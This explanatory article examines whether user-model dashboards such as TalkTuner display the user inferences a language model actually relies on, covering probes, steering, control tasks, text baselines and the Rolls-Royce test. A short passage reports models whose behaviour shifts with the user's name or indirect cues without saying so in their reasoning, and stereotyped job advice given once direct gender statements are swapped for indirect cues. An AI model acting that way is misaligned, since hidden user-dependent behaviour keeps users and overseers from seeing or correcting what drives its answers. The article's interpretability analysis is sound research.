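# Does a Displayed User Profile Show What the Language Model Actually Uses?

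## What is a language model's picture of its user?

A chatbot's *user model* is the internal state in which the underlying language model represents attributes of the person it is talking to, such as age, gender, education, wealth or nationality. Nobody programs this state. If it forms, it does so while the network processes the conversation, and it can change the chatbot's answers. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives an example. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower, without naming a country, and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The chatbot gives the rate for the euro. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the chatbot would have given the rate for the yen.

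Researchers can read inferences like this out of a network's internals and show them to the user as a profile, but this doesn't establish that those inferences shaped the network's answer.

### Inside a transformer

The language models behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, each list has 2,880 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second part (the MLP), which works on each token's list separately. Both parts read the list and add their result to it without overwriting what came before, so the list at each position is a running total, which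 researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*Activations* are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. A conversation of 500 tokens produces about 35 million of them in the residual stream of GPT-OSS 20B (500 positions times 24 layers times 2,880 entries). None has a label such as "gender", so if the network has inferred something about the user, someone has to work out how the activations encode it.

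### Reading and editing activations

The usual tool for finding it is a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, wrote 2,500 messages in which a made-up user states their gender, race and class. One reads "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". The neighbour is there so that the probe has to learn about the speaker and cannot get by on the word "rich". They ran each message through four open models and recorded the residual stream at the last token of every layer. Then they fitted, for each attribute and layer, a formula of this kind:

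score = w · h + b,  probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here h is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further h lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the user being, say, a woman. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes at the best layer scored 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for the smallest of the four models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested the same probes on messages that mentioned only a job. For GPT-OSS, the gender scores closely followed the real share of women in each occupation, with a rank correlation of 0.82. So whatever the probe detects when users state their gender also varies when they mention only a job, such as nurse or plumber.

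An edit goes the other way and changes the activations while the model is running. The simplest edit is steering, which adds a vector v, at some strength α, to the residual stream:

h ← h + αv

If v is a probe's direction for gender, the edit pushes the model towards one gender without changing the user's words. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered along the race direction and asked the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As they raised α, the guesses shifted from one country to the other. Other edits include patching, which swaps in activations from a run on a different input, and erasure, which removes the information that predicts an attribute.

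### Why researchers suspected a user model

The idea owes much to a conversation that Fernanda Viégas, a Harvard computer scientist and native speaker of Portuguese, had with ChatGPT in that language in 2023, as Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box*. Portuguese adjectives that describe the person addressed usually take a masculine or feminine ending, so a chatbot can't go on for long without choosing one. Viégas asked what to wear to a formal work event, and ChatGPT suggested a suit and addressed her as a man. When she proposed a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. It did not acknowledge the change, according to a report of one of her talks in The Harvard Crimson (2023). She and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the system had an internal model of gender.

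In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) are careful about how much this one exchange can show. They call the switch hardly surprising, since it reflects the statistics of the training text and would be expected even from a "giant Markov chain", a program that only tabulates which words tend to follow which. They suspect something more because of findings in other networks. For instance, researchers had found a representation of the board inside a language model that learned only from transcripts of the board game Othello. A chatbot might likewise represent the person typing, with a gender feature that flipped from male to female when the dress came up. In footnotes, they leave it to "the reader at OpenAI" to check this, and suggest that English speakers can see the effect by giving the chatbot a first name, requesting a short third-person text about the person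 with that name, and looking at the pronouns.

The essay mainly proposed an interface design. Viégas and Wattenberg wanted chatbots to have gauges, as cars do, in a panel beside the conversation. The panel would show the "User Model," their name for the network's model of the person it is interacting with, and the "System Model," the network's model of itself, which might include whether it is currently producing fiction or fact. They compared the panel to the touchscreen in a Tesla, which draws the surrounding traffic as the software has detected it. When a car on the screen jumps between lanes, the driver learns that the software's picture of the road is unreliable. Similarly, a profile that wavers between adult and child could show a user that the chatbot's picture of them is unreliable.

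All this was conjecture, and Viégas and Wattenberg said in the essay that they had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system. The evidence came later, from models whose activations outsiders can read. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) built a working prototype of the panel, TalkTuner, on one of them. In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg "would speculate" that ChatGPT has a model of the user's gender in every language. In *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), they wrote more firmly that it "appears to have" one.

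Definitions of the user model still vary in strictness. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, describe it as a set of directions in the residual stream. Choi and colleagues allow more complicated shapes, but they require that the features they extract causally affect the responses as well as correlate with the attribute. They also warn that the "true" internal representation of an attribute may not be well defined. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat "the user model" as a separate hypothesis for each attribute in each network, since it may be true for gender but false for mood.

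A user model also differs from a commercial chatbot's memory feature, which stores text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024. The coding tool Claude Code puts a logged-in user's email address into the model's context. Such text is a cue that a person can read directly, and the network may or may not infer something from it.

### Four things that can come apart

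Rosa, an invented user, lives in Canada. She has told a chatbot about a week she spent sketching near the Eiffel Tower, and she spells "colour" with a u. A panel beside the chat lists her country as France. When she asks the chatbot where it thinks she lives, it replies that her spelling suggests the United Kingdom. She then asks where to renew her driver's licence, and it directs her to the DMV, the office that issues licences in many American states.

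| | Term | For Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | True attribute | Canada |
| What the display shows | Displayed profile | France |
| What the model says when asked | Stated belief | United Kingdom |
| What its answers take for granted | Revealed belief | United States |

The display should match the last row, even though the first row is the one Rosa can check. If it doesn't match the last row, it can't explain why the chatbot gave her the DMV. A display that shows a mistake about Rosa may still be working correctly. If the chatbot were answering her as though she lived in France, "France" is what she would need to see. Choi and colleagues set the same target for their own readouts, which should match the beliefs that later behaviour reveals, whether or not those beliefs fit the real person.

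Gaps like Rosa's also occur in real models. *What gives you away*, an August 2026 post about probes on small open models, describes a case in which the readout differs from the truth. On Llama-3.2-3B, a gender probe reads a neutral message as male with probability 0.94, a score of about +2.75 in the formula above. Adding "As a dad of three" raises the score to +5.5. Adding "As a mum of three" lowers it by about the same amount, but only to zero, which is a probability of one half. The phrase moves the score in the expected direction, but the panel would still show a mother as equally likely to be male or female. It is unclear whether the male default comes from the language model or the probe. When asked outright after a neutral message, the model guessed "male" 78% of the time, while the probe read male 85% of the time.

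A model's answers can also depend on assumptions about the user that it won't openly reason from. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 to choose between two jobs for a user who wrote "as a man" or "as a woman", and it declined more than 98% of the time. When they replaced that statement with a sport stored in the chatbot's memory, GPT-5 answered, and it picked the job stereotyped as male in 82.7% of cases for typically male sports. The paper gives 62.5% for typically female sports, but its wording doesn't make fully clear whether this counts jobs stereotyped as male or jobs that fit the stereotype. Either way, the advice varied with the sport. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *user awareness in frontier models* that a model behaves differently with users it recognises by name, but rarely mentions the user in its written reasoning.

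### Two routes from a conversation to an answer

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment does not establish that GPT-5 acts on a gender it has inferred, though they describe it that way. They had no access to GPT-5's activations, and the model could have linked a sport to a job without inferring gender.

In the Portuguese dress example, attention lets the network draw on the word *vestido* ("dress") from several sentences back when it is about to produce an adjective. Portuguese sentences about wearing a *vestido* contain a lot of feminine adjectives, and a network could learn that regularity and produce the right ending without representing anybody's gender. On this direct route, words in the prompt influence words in the reply without going through a user model. On the other route, the dress first changes the user model so that it represents the user as a woman, and that representation then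 determines the ending. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) posed the question as "A world model or a word model?" in the slides for a lecture, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, where they drew both routes as arrows from input to output.

Both routes run through activations, as everything in a transformer does, but the direct route bypasses the activations that represent the user. Both routes produce the same adjective, so the reply doesn't show which one the model used. Editing the user model could distinguish them. If the user model selects the ending, pushing it back towards "male" should restore the masculine ending, even with the dress still in the text. If the association is direct, the same push should leave the ending unchanged.

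*What gives you away* includes one small trial of this kind. A user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe reads male at 0.88. Adding a single emoji changes the reading to female at 0.90, and the reply focuses more on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the activations back towards male, with the emoji still in the prompt, removes the extra reassurance. This is the expected result if the emoji affects the reply through the user model. However, the trial covers only one prompt on a small model, and steering moves the reading to male at 0.998, well above the original 0.88, so it may do more than undo the emoji's effect.

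Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiments also don't test whether a model's internal representation of the user affects ordinary advice. All three of their steering questions asked the model to guess something about the user (the parents' country, a first name, a neighbourhood), so the steering shows only that the directions affect what a model says about a user when asked. Their career and sport recommendations came from changing the prompt, with no edit to the activations. These results show that cues affect advice, but not whether they do so through the internal state. Testing that requires an experiment that follows a cue into the internal state and from there into the answer, as causal mediation analysis does.

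A language model may rely on a model of its user in some replies and on direct associations in others. Viégas and Wattenberg expected a typical network to combine interpretable models with many memorised statistics, and one reply could draw on both. For example, the user model might set the tone while a direct association supplies an adjective. Judging a display therefore requires finding out which route produced a particular reply and whether the display shows the state on that route. Even when an inference about the user did shape the reply, the display can fail, because a network may contain several representations of the same attribute and a probe may read one that has no effect on anything the chatbot writes.

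## What does a user-model dashboard show, and how was it built?

TalkTuner, the first working version of the panel that Viégas and Wattenberg had proposed, appeared in June 2024. They built it at Harvard with Yida Chen and nine other colleagues and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot that is small and old by current standards. Meta had released the model's weights the year before.

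The panel sits beside the chat and covers four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Under each attribute it lists the possible values, each with a confidence score, and updates the scores after every turn. The user can also switch a value on. In the team's demonstration, someone asking for clothing advice switches on "male" and regenerates the answer, and the new suggestions are more masculine.

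TalkTuner has only two values for gender. The team originally included non-binary users, but dropped the category after finding that the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers conflated non-binary identity with sexual orientation. TalkTuner therefore can't display a non-binary user's gender correctly, even if the network represents it correctly.

TalkTuner doesn't show the chatbot's model of itself, which was the other half of the original proposal. A later study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), tried something similar by showing participants a ring-shaped diagram of the chatbot's traits, with desirable ones in green and potentially harmful ones in red.

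### Training conversations and probes

To train probes, the team needed thousands of conversations with users whose attributes they knew. Real data of this kind is scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users with an assigned attribute, such as an older adult or a person with a college degree. Garg (2026) re-analysed the released set in *How High Is 0.6?* and reports between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. To check the labels, the team had GPT-4 read the conversations and classify the users, then compared its classifications with the assigned attributes.

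This check tests whether the text makes the attribute recognisable, not whether real people with that attribute write that way. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) object in *Reading Between the Prompts* that these conversations convey the attribute mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. If GPT-3.5 portrays women as people who ask about skincare, a probe for "woman" may learn to detect skincare. The LessWrong post *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* reuses TalkTuner's age conversations on the smaller Llama-3.2 3B. It reports that "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" consistently activated the probe's direction for a child.

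The probes are logistic, like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's, with a separate set of weights w for each possible value. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the list of activations h has 5,120 entries at each token position. Age has four sets of weights, for child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Each set gives its own probability, and the four probabilities need not add up to one.

The formula doesn't specify which h to use, and there are many options because a conversation has hundreds of token positions and LLaMa2Chat-13B has 40 layers. The team chose one position for the display and another for the edits.

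### Where the displayed numbers come from

The numbers on the panel come from what the team calls reading probes. To get the reading for age, the system appends the words "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation so far, without showing them to the user. It then runs the network on the extended text and applies the probe to the activations at the end. It does the same for the other attributes, with the attribute's name changed.

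The extra sentence is useful because the natural next token after "the age of this user is" is an age, so the network has to bring whatever it can infer about age to that position. Without the sentence, the same information might be spread over many positions or mixed with everything else the network uses to produce its reply.

The buttons use a different set of probes, called control probes. The team trained these on the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing appended. The chatbot starts its answer from this position.

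Both sets predict the assigned attributes of the role-played users very well:

| Attribute | Number of values | Accuracy from guessing the commonest value | Reading probes | Control probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 3 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probes win on every attribute, by two or three percentage points. On accuracy alone, they are the natural choice for a display.

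### What the buttons change

When a user switches on a value, the system steers the answer by adding that value's probe weights to the residual stream in layers 20 to 29, with strength N = 8. The team tested this edit on 30 questions per attribute whose answers could plausibly depend on the user, and had GPT-4 judge whether the edited answers suited the intended kind of user. Depending on the attribute, edits succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions with the control probes and on 80% to 93% with the reading probes.

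The probes that read the attribute better are therefore worse at steering the answers. With 30 questions, the difference between 80% and 93% is four answers. That would be weak evidence for any single attribute, but the lowest score with control probes equals the highest score with reading probes, so the pattern doesn't depend on a chance result for one attribute.

Some of the edited answers differ in substance as well as tone. In one example, the chatbot answers the same question about flights to Hawaii by suggesting direct flights after an edit towards high socioeconomic status and connecting flights after an edit towards low status. The effect also grows with the strength of the edit. As the team raised N for the "upper class" direction, LLaMa2Chat recommended increasingly expensive cars and New York apartments.

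The Hawaii example is the best argument for having a panel. A person who receives only the connecting flights can't tell that a different assumption about their income would have produced a different list. The example also shows that LLaMa2Chat contains directions that can change its advice the way an assumption about income would, but not that the chatbot had made such an assumption about anyone before the team edited it.

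The success rates also depend on which answers GPT-4 rates as suitable for each kind of user. If GPT-4 has the same stereotypes as LLaMa2Chat, it will count an answer full of sports and barbecues as a success for "male". This is only a limited problem, since the test is meant to show whether the edit moves answers towards LLaMa2Chat's own stereotype of the group. But language models wrote the training conversations, checked the labels and judged the edited answers, and people were involved only in the user study.

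### The panel in front of real users

Nineteen people chatted with the system and saw the panel's profile of them change. The readings became more accurate as the conversations went on. After six turns, they were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate.

The 78% figure is hard to judge without knowing what a constant guess would score. If most of the participants were adults with a college education, a panel that always displayed "adult" and "college" would do well on two of the three attributes. A constant guess can be hard to beat on such data. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) had Kimi K2.6, a far stronger model, guess the demographics of real users from their conversations. On one of the datasets, Kimi beat always naming the most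 common group only for gender and English proficiency.

On the other hand, the TalkTuner probes had trained only on role-played users and could have failed completely on real ones. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on prompts of the same kind, but only around 0.4 on natural conversations. For the natural conversations, the correct answer was the attribute to which the model itself gave the highest probability in a multiple-choice question. TalkTuner's training conversations were more natural than these prompts, which may have helped. Still, 78% is well below the 94% to 98% that the reading probes reached on role-played users.

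The panel was also right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below the 78% average after six turns, so they can't be a breakdown of that average. With 19 participants, a few people could account for much of the large gap between men and women.

Participants' reactions were mostly favourable. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. Some used it to discover that the chatbot gave women shorter, less detailed answers than men, which tended to reduce their trust. One participant pointed out that a person of low socioeconomic status might feel uncomfortable selecting "low" by hand.

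Participants also tended, understandably, to trust the chatbot more when the panel was right about them. But the panel is meant to match what the chatbot assumes when it answers, as in the case of Rosa and the DMV, and the panel's mistakes about users are more useful for testing that match than its correct guesses.

One man in the study received suggestions for dresses, and the panel wrongly showed his gender as female. If the panel had been good at detecting users' actual gender but had no connection to the chatbot's behaviour, it would have shown "male" and left the dresses unexplained. A display of the truth about a user differs from a display of the chatbot's assumption only when the chatbot is wrong, and here the panel's error matched the error in the advice.

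This is evidence that the panel tracks something about the model, but one case is not much evidence, and this one has at least one other explanation. Some words in the man's messages may have led the network to suggest dresses by direct association, and also pushed the probe towards "female". The panel and the advice would then agree because the same words influenced both. If the system took its reading after the chatbot replied, the word "dress" in the reply could also have raised the score for "female".

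### Does the panel show what the chatbot uses?

TalkTuner's results are fairly good evidence that a probe can predict the attributes of role-played users from LLaMa2Chat's activations, and that certain edits change the chatbot's answers as a change of user would. Together, these findings don't establish that the panel shows the inference behind the chatbot's answer, because the activations that the panel reads don't occur when the chatbot writes an ordinary answer.

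A user might mention her grandchildren and then ask how many kilometres there are in five miles. The answer is about eight, whatever her age, so the network may never infer her age while answering. To update the panel, however, the system appends "I think the age of this user is", which the network has to complete with an age. It infers one from the mention of grandchildren, and the panel displays "older adult" with high confidence. The panel correctly shows what the network can infer when prompted, but the network didn't use that inference to answer her question.

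In a transformer like LLaMa2Chat, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the appended sentence can't change any activation in the conversation before it. The sentence adds new positions after the conversation, and the probe reads the last of them. Some of the information there may be copied from what the model had already inferred, and some may be inferred only in response to the sentence. The probe's accuracy can't distinguish between the two, because it would be the same in either case.

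Research on other kinds of probe suggests that such prompts can matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studies directions in activations that separate true statements from false ones. The direction changes when the prompt includes the question "Is the following correct?" and an "Answer" cue. Replacing the final colon with a full stop makes little difference, but without the cue, the direction is again very close to the one for the bare statement. Although truth isn't a user attribute and TalkTuner's sentence isn't a question, the result is relevant because it shows that a cue calling for an answer can change what a probe finds, even when the statement stays the same.

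The control probes provide some evidence against the objection. They read the end of the user's message, before any sentence about the user's age or gender is appended, and still reach accuracies of 0.91 to 0.96, so the appended sentence isn't necessary for predicting the attribute. But high accuracy at that position doesn't require an inference about the user. Garg trained classifiers on the wording of TalkTuner's conversations, without a language model, and they reached 0.92 to 0.98. Each control probe scored lower than the text-only classifier for the same attribute. The role-played users reveal their attributes so plainly that a network could carry forward enough of their wording for a probe to succeed without representing the user at all. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a user model.

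Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a probe's reading after the appended sentence can differ from what the model says when asked directly. They used TalkTuner's sentence, kept it out of the dialogue history, and added a "no information" option to their probes. They then simulated users who never stated their race but talked about things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B classified users as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. Yet when the simulated users asked directly about their own demographics, none of the three models tested named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time.

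It is less clear whether the model uses it in ordinary answers. For some groups and models, Neplenbroek and colleagues also found the stereotype in answers to indirect requests. After stereotypically Asian topics came up, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a story about a festival "from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop. In that case, the reading and the belief revealed in the answer moved in the same direction. For other groups, the reading moved but the answers showed no significant change, so a panel based on the reading would have displayed an assumption that had no visible effect on them.

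The extra "no information" option also matters for displays, because TalkTuner can only show that the network has no estimate by giving every value a low score. Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes consistently selected the option after introductions that revealed nothing, but for Llama and Gemma the age readings still drifted towards "child" during neutral conversations. The LessWrong replication found the same default in the model's own answers. Its probes read age with up to 95% accuracy when TalkTuner's sentence was appended, but the model overwhelmingly answered "child" when asked directly. A commenter there suspected that some of the probes' accuracy came from the appended sentence and the topics of the conversations, and asked for results on a different kind of conversation.

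TalkTuner's panel displays a reading along one direction, but its buttons change the activations along another, the control probe's direction, in a run that never contained the appended sentence. The buttons' success is therefore evidence mainly about a direction that the panel doesn't display. A user who sees "female: 90%", switches on "male" and gets a different answer will naturally conclude that the number on the screen was responsible for the first answer, even though the edit didn't change the quantity behind that number.

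Edits along the displayed direction still succeeded on at least 80% of the questions, which would be surprising if it had nothing to do with how LLaMa2Chat adapts to users. Given the two success rates, the reading probes probably pick up something related to what affects the answers, along with other things that predict the attribute but affect the answers less. The difference between the two kinds of direction is a general problem with probes.

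A panel could avoid part of this problem by displaying readings from the control probes. These readings are taken at the position where the answer begins, along the same direction in which the buttons push the activations. On the role-played conversations, accuracy would drop by two or three points. Researchers would still need evidence that ordinary answers depend on that direction, because an edit of strength 8 across ten layers may push the activations further than any real conversation does.

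The TalkTuner team acknowledged much of this. They reported that their most accurate probes gave less effective control, and they ran the user study partly to test whether results from synthetic conversations would carry over to people. In a colloquium talk four months after the paper, Viégas (2024) presented the probes and then asked how one can be sure that the internal model mediates the output. In the group's 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues apply causal mediation analysis to several chatbots. They call the analysis "delicate" because the cues are subtle and other variables can produce the same behaviour.

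## Does a probe detect a belief about the user, or only the words in the conversation?

A rich person who talks to a chatbot will probably mention expensive things, and the network has to represent those things to discuss them. A probe for wealth can score well by detecting representations of yachts and private schools, even if the network has inferred nothing about the user. This is especially easy with TalkTuner's conversations, because language models wrote them to express the attribute being probed.

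Garg points out that a model's activations can't hold more information about an attribute than the text they came from. A probe's accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the model has a belief about the user. If a conversation mentions a yacht, for example, a probe could detect wealth whether the network has associated it with the user or only with the yacht.

### The Rolls-Royce test

In their October 2024 talk, Viégas and Wattenberg described a test for this. Their probe read "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as the message of a wealthy user, and they asked whether it had captured an attribute of the user or merely of the user's words. They put a series of car brands into two sentences:

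- I have a {brand} car
- George told me his friend has a {brand} car

The brands were ordered by average market price, from Kia and Hyundai up to Bugatti and Rolls-Royce. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the probe's prediction of the user's socioeconomic status.

To see why the comparison works, suppose the probe does no more than add up a weight for each word:

score = (weights of the words in the template) + (weight of the brand)

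Replacing Kia with Rolls-Royce changes only the last term, and by the same amount in both sentences. If Kia had a weight of −1 and Rolls-Royce +3, the score would rise by 4 whether the car belonged to the user or to George's friend. Adding weights for pairs of neighbouring words wouldn't separate the two cases, because "a Kia" and "Kia car" occur in both sentences. A rise of 4 in the first sentence and 0 in the second requires something that tracks who owns the car.

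| "I have a …" | "George told me …" | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with price | Flat | The probe responds to wealth attached to the user |
| Rises with price | Rises as steeply | The probe responds to the brand, whoever owns the car |
| Rises with price | Rises less steeply | The probe does some of both, or the network infers a little from the company the user keeps |
| Flat | Flat | The probe ignores car brands, and may still respond to other cues |

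Viégas and Wattenberg also tried "My dad has a {brand} car". Here the probe's reading should vary with the brand, because a parent's Rolls-Royce is real evidence about the user's circumstances, while a car owned by a friend of George's is hardly any. A probe that responded to luxury goods only after the words "I have" would be right to ignore the car in the George sentence but wrong to ignore the father's.

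They took the results as support for a user model. The results are encouraging for this probe, but the test covers only one attribute and one kind of possession, and other probes need their own version of it. The gender probe in *What gives you away* does poorly on a similar comparison. "My husband and I" raises its "male" reading from the default 0.94 to 0.97, although most people with a husband are women. After a commenter asked about this, the author found that "My husband and I" consistently scored more male than "My wife and I", while "I have a husband" read as female. Mentioning a brother or sister also moved the reading towards that person's gender. The probe is therefore at least partly detecting the gender of the people mentioned in the sentence.

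Research on how networks represent several people at once suggests how such mix-ups could arise. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B texts in which a user describes eight characters in turn. At the end of a sentence about one character, they could read off both that character's trait and the previous character's, along largely separate directions. The pattern was the same when the user and the assistant described themselves, and the network had no special place for facts about the user. The study used traits such as patience and ambition, so demographic attributes might work differently. If they don't, a probe trained on conversations in which users mostly discuss themselves could easily learn to read the traits of whoever is being discussed, even when that person isn't the user.

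### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task from its training labels with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language network that predates today's chatbots, and with probes that label each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. The network can't have learned these labels, and a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then computed:

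selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task. But the small neural network can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, which most researchers who study user models already use.

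A user attribute belongs to a whole conversation, so the control task needs adapting. One could give each topic a random label. For example, every conversation about gardening could be labelled "female" and every conversation about chess "male". If a gender probe scored 0.91 on the real labels and 0.88 on the random ones, its selectivity would be only 0.03, and the 0.91 could easily come from recognising topics.

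*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the control task. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal classifier for that task just memorises each word's label. The two tasks therefore differ in more than whether the network could have learned them.

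A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes a property. That is too strong for user attributes, because a probe for expensive cars could be highly selective and still give the same reading for George's friend as for the user.

### Four baselines for a user-attribute probe

The cheapest baseline is a classifier trained on the text alone. Garg calls its score the floor and asks how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

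share = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

TalkTuner's gender probe scores 0.94 against a floor of 0.92, which is about a quarter of the room between the floor and a perfect score. Garg warns against reading much into such figures when the room is this small, since a difference of one point changes them a lot. Other probes score well above the floor. For example, earlier researchers trained probes to predict the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of Llama 2. The spelling of the place names alone gives a score of 0.61, and the probe on the largest model reaches 0.91, which is 77% of the remaining room. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports 90% for probes that classify how demanding a question is, against 73% for a classifier that counts words. So probes can pass this test, but TalkTuner's conversations leave too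 little room above the floor for it.

One way to distinguish the two is to test probes on inputs whose wording misleads. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 deceptive requests, the probes were right about the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text classifiers. A similar test for a user model could use a pensioner who writes in teenage slang, or a millionaire who asks for the cheapest flight.

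A second comparison is between a probe's accuracy on the raw word vectors and its accuracy in the middle of the network. If the probe does as well on the word vectors, it may need nothing that the network computes. Before any attention layer has run, the last token's list contains nothing about the earlier words, so a probe there can only score at chance. A fairer baseline would average the word vectors over the whole conversation. Accuracy can reveal little in such comparisons. In Hewitt and Liang's results, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that ran over ELMo's word vectors, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6, 26.0 and 31.4 respectively.

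A third option is to train a control probe on shuffled labels, though its usefulness depends on which conversations the labels are shuffled among. Shuffling them across all conversations leaves nothing to learn, so any probe should fall to chance on new data. This mainly catches leaks between the training and test sets. Shuffling only among conversations on the same topic is more useful because it preserves the link between topic and attribute and removes everything else. The gap between the real probe and the control then shows what the real probe detects beyond the topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for a different purpose. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. A probe could simply rely on the state's position in the chain, so the researchers shuffled labels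 within each position. All 50 probes still beat their controls.

The fourth baseline is a test on topics or sources that the probe never saw in training. When Garg trained the text classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by LLaMa2Chat, their accuracy fell from 0.92–0.98 to 0.76–0.90. The classifiers had therefore partly learned how GPT-3.5 portrays each group. A probe that stayed as accurate on this split would be much better evidence for a user model than one that scored 0.98 on the original data.

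The question is even harder to answer for real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested probes on Gemma 3 12B, with no participant appearing in both the training and the test data. The probes beat guessing in the later layers for most attributes, but on one dataset the scores generally stayed below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also found that the topic of a conversation predicted the model's later advice much better than the user's demographics did. Average salary recommendations differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, and by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Topic is therefore a particularly troublesome shortcut, because a probe that detects topics would often agree with the advice, and a display built on it would look right even if the model did not represent the user at all.

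### Changing one feature of a message at a time

*What gives you away* measures which details of a message change a probe's output, whereas baselines evaluate the probe over a whole dataset. It is a forum post by a single author, who made the messages with help from Claude, so it deserves less weight than a full study, but its design is good. The author took 48 neutral messages about everyday topics such as travel, cooking and tech support, and changed one feature of each at a time. The ten kinds of edit included adding an emoji, using slang, making the grammar more complex, removing punctuation and adding words like "cheapest" or "five-star". For each of the resulting 520 pairs of messages, the author measured how much the edit changed the output of probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood on Llama-3.2-3B, and compared this with the effect of random edits.

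An emoji had the largest effect on the probe's reading of gender, ahead of an explicit statement by the user about themselves (z-scores of 23.4 and 14.2). For education, complex grammar had the largest effect, just ahead of explicit statements (7.2 and 6.8). Luxury words changed the reading of socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, and budget words in only 1 of 16. Switching to British spelling or writing out contractions had almost no effect on any attribute.

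The average effect of an emoji is smaller than the post's turbulence example suggests. On average, an emoji moved the gender score by 0.62, against 0.035 for a random edit. A neutral message starts at about +2.75, so a shift of 0.62 lowers the probability of "male" from 0.94 to roughly 0.89. The reading flipped in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. In the turbulence example, which is the only message whose reply the author examined, the emoji moved the score by about 4.2, nearly seven times the average.

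The emoji kept 89% of its effect when the author moved it from the end of the message to the middle, so the effect doesn't come mainly from the emoji being close to the position the probe reads. The author also retrained the probes on three other models from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families and repeated the test on all 520 pairs. The pattern of effects correlated with the original at 0.88 to 0.92, but the sizes of the effects varied. On two of the models, the emoji effect on gender was less than half as large.

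This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The probes follow TalkTuner's recipe, and if all four sets were trained on the same role-played conversations, they could have learned the same tendencies of the language models that wrote them. If the role-played women used more emojis, every probe would learn to associate emojis with women, regardless of what the network being tested represents. Running a text-only classifier on the 520 pairs would help check this. If it produced the same pattern, the results would reflect the training conversations at least as much as the four networks.

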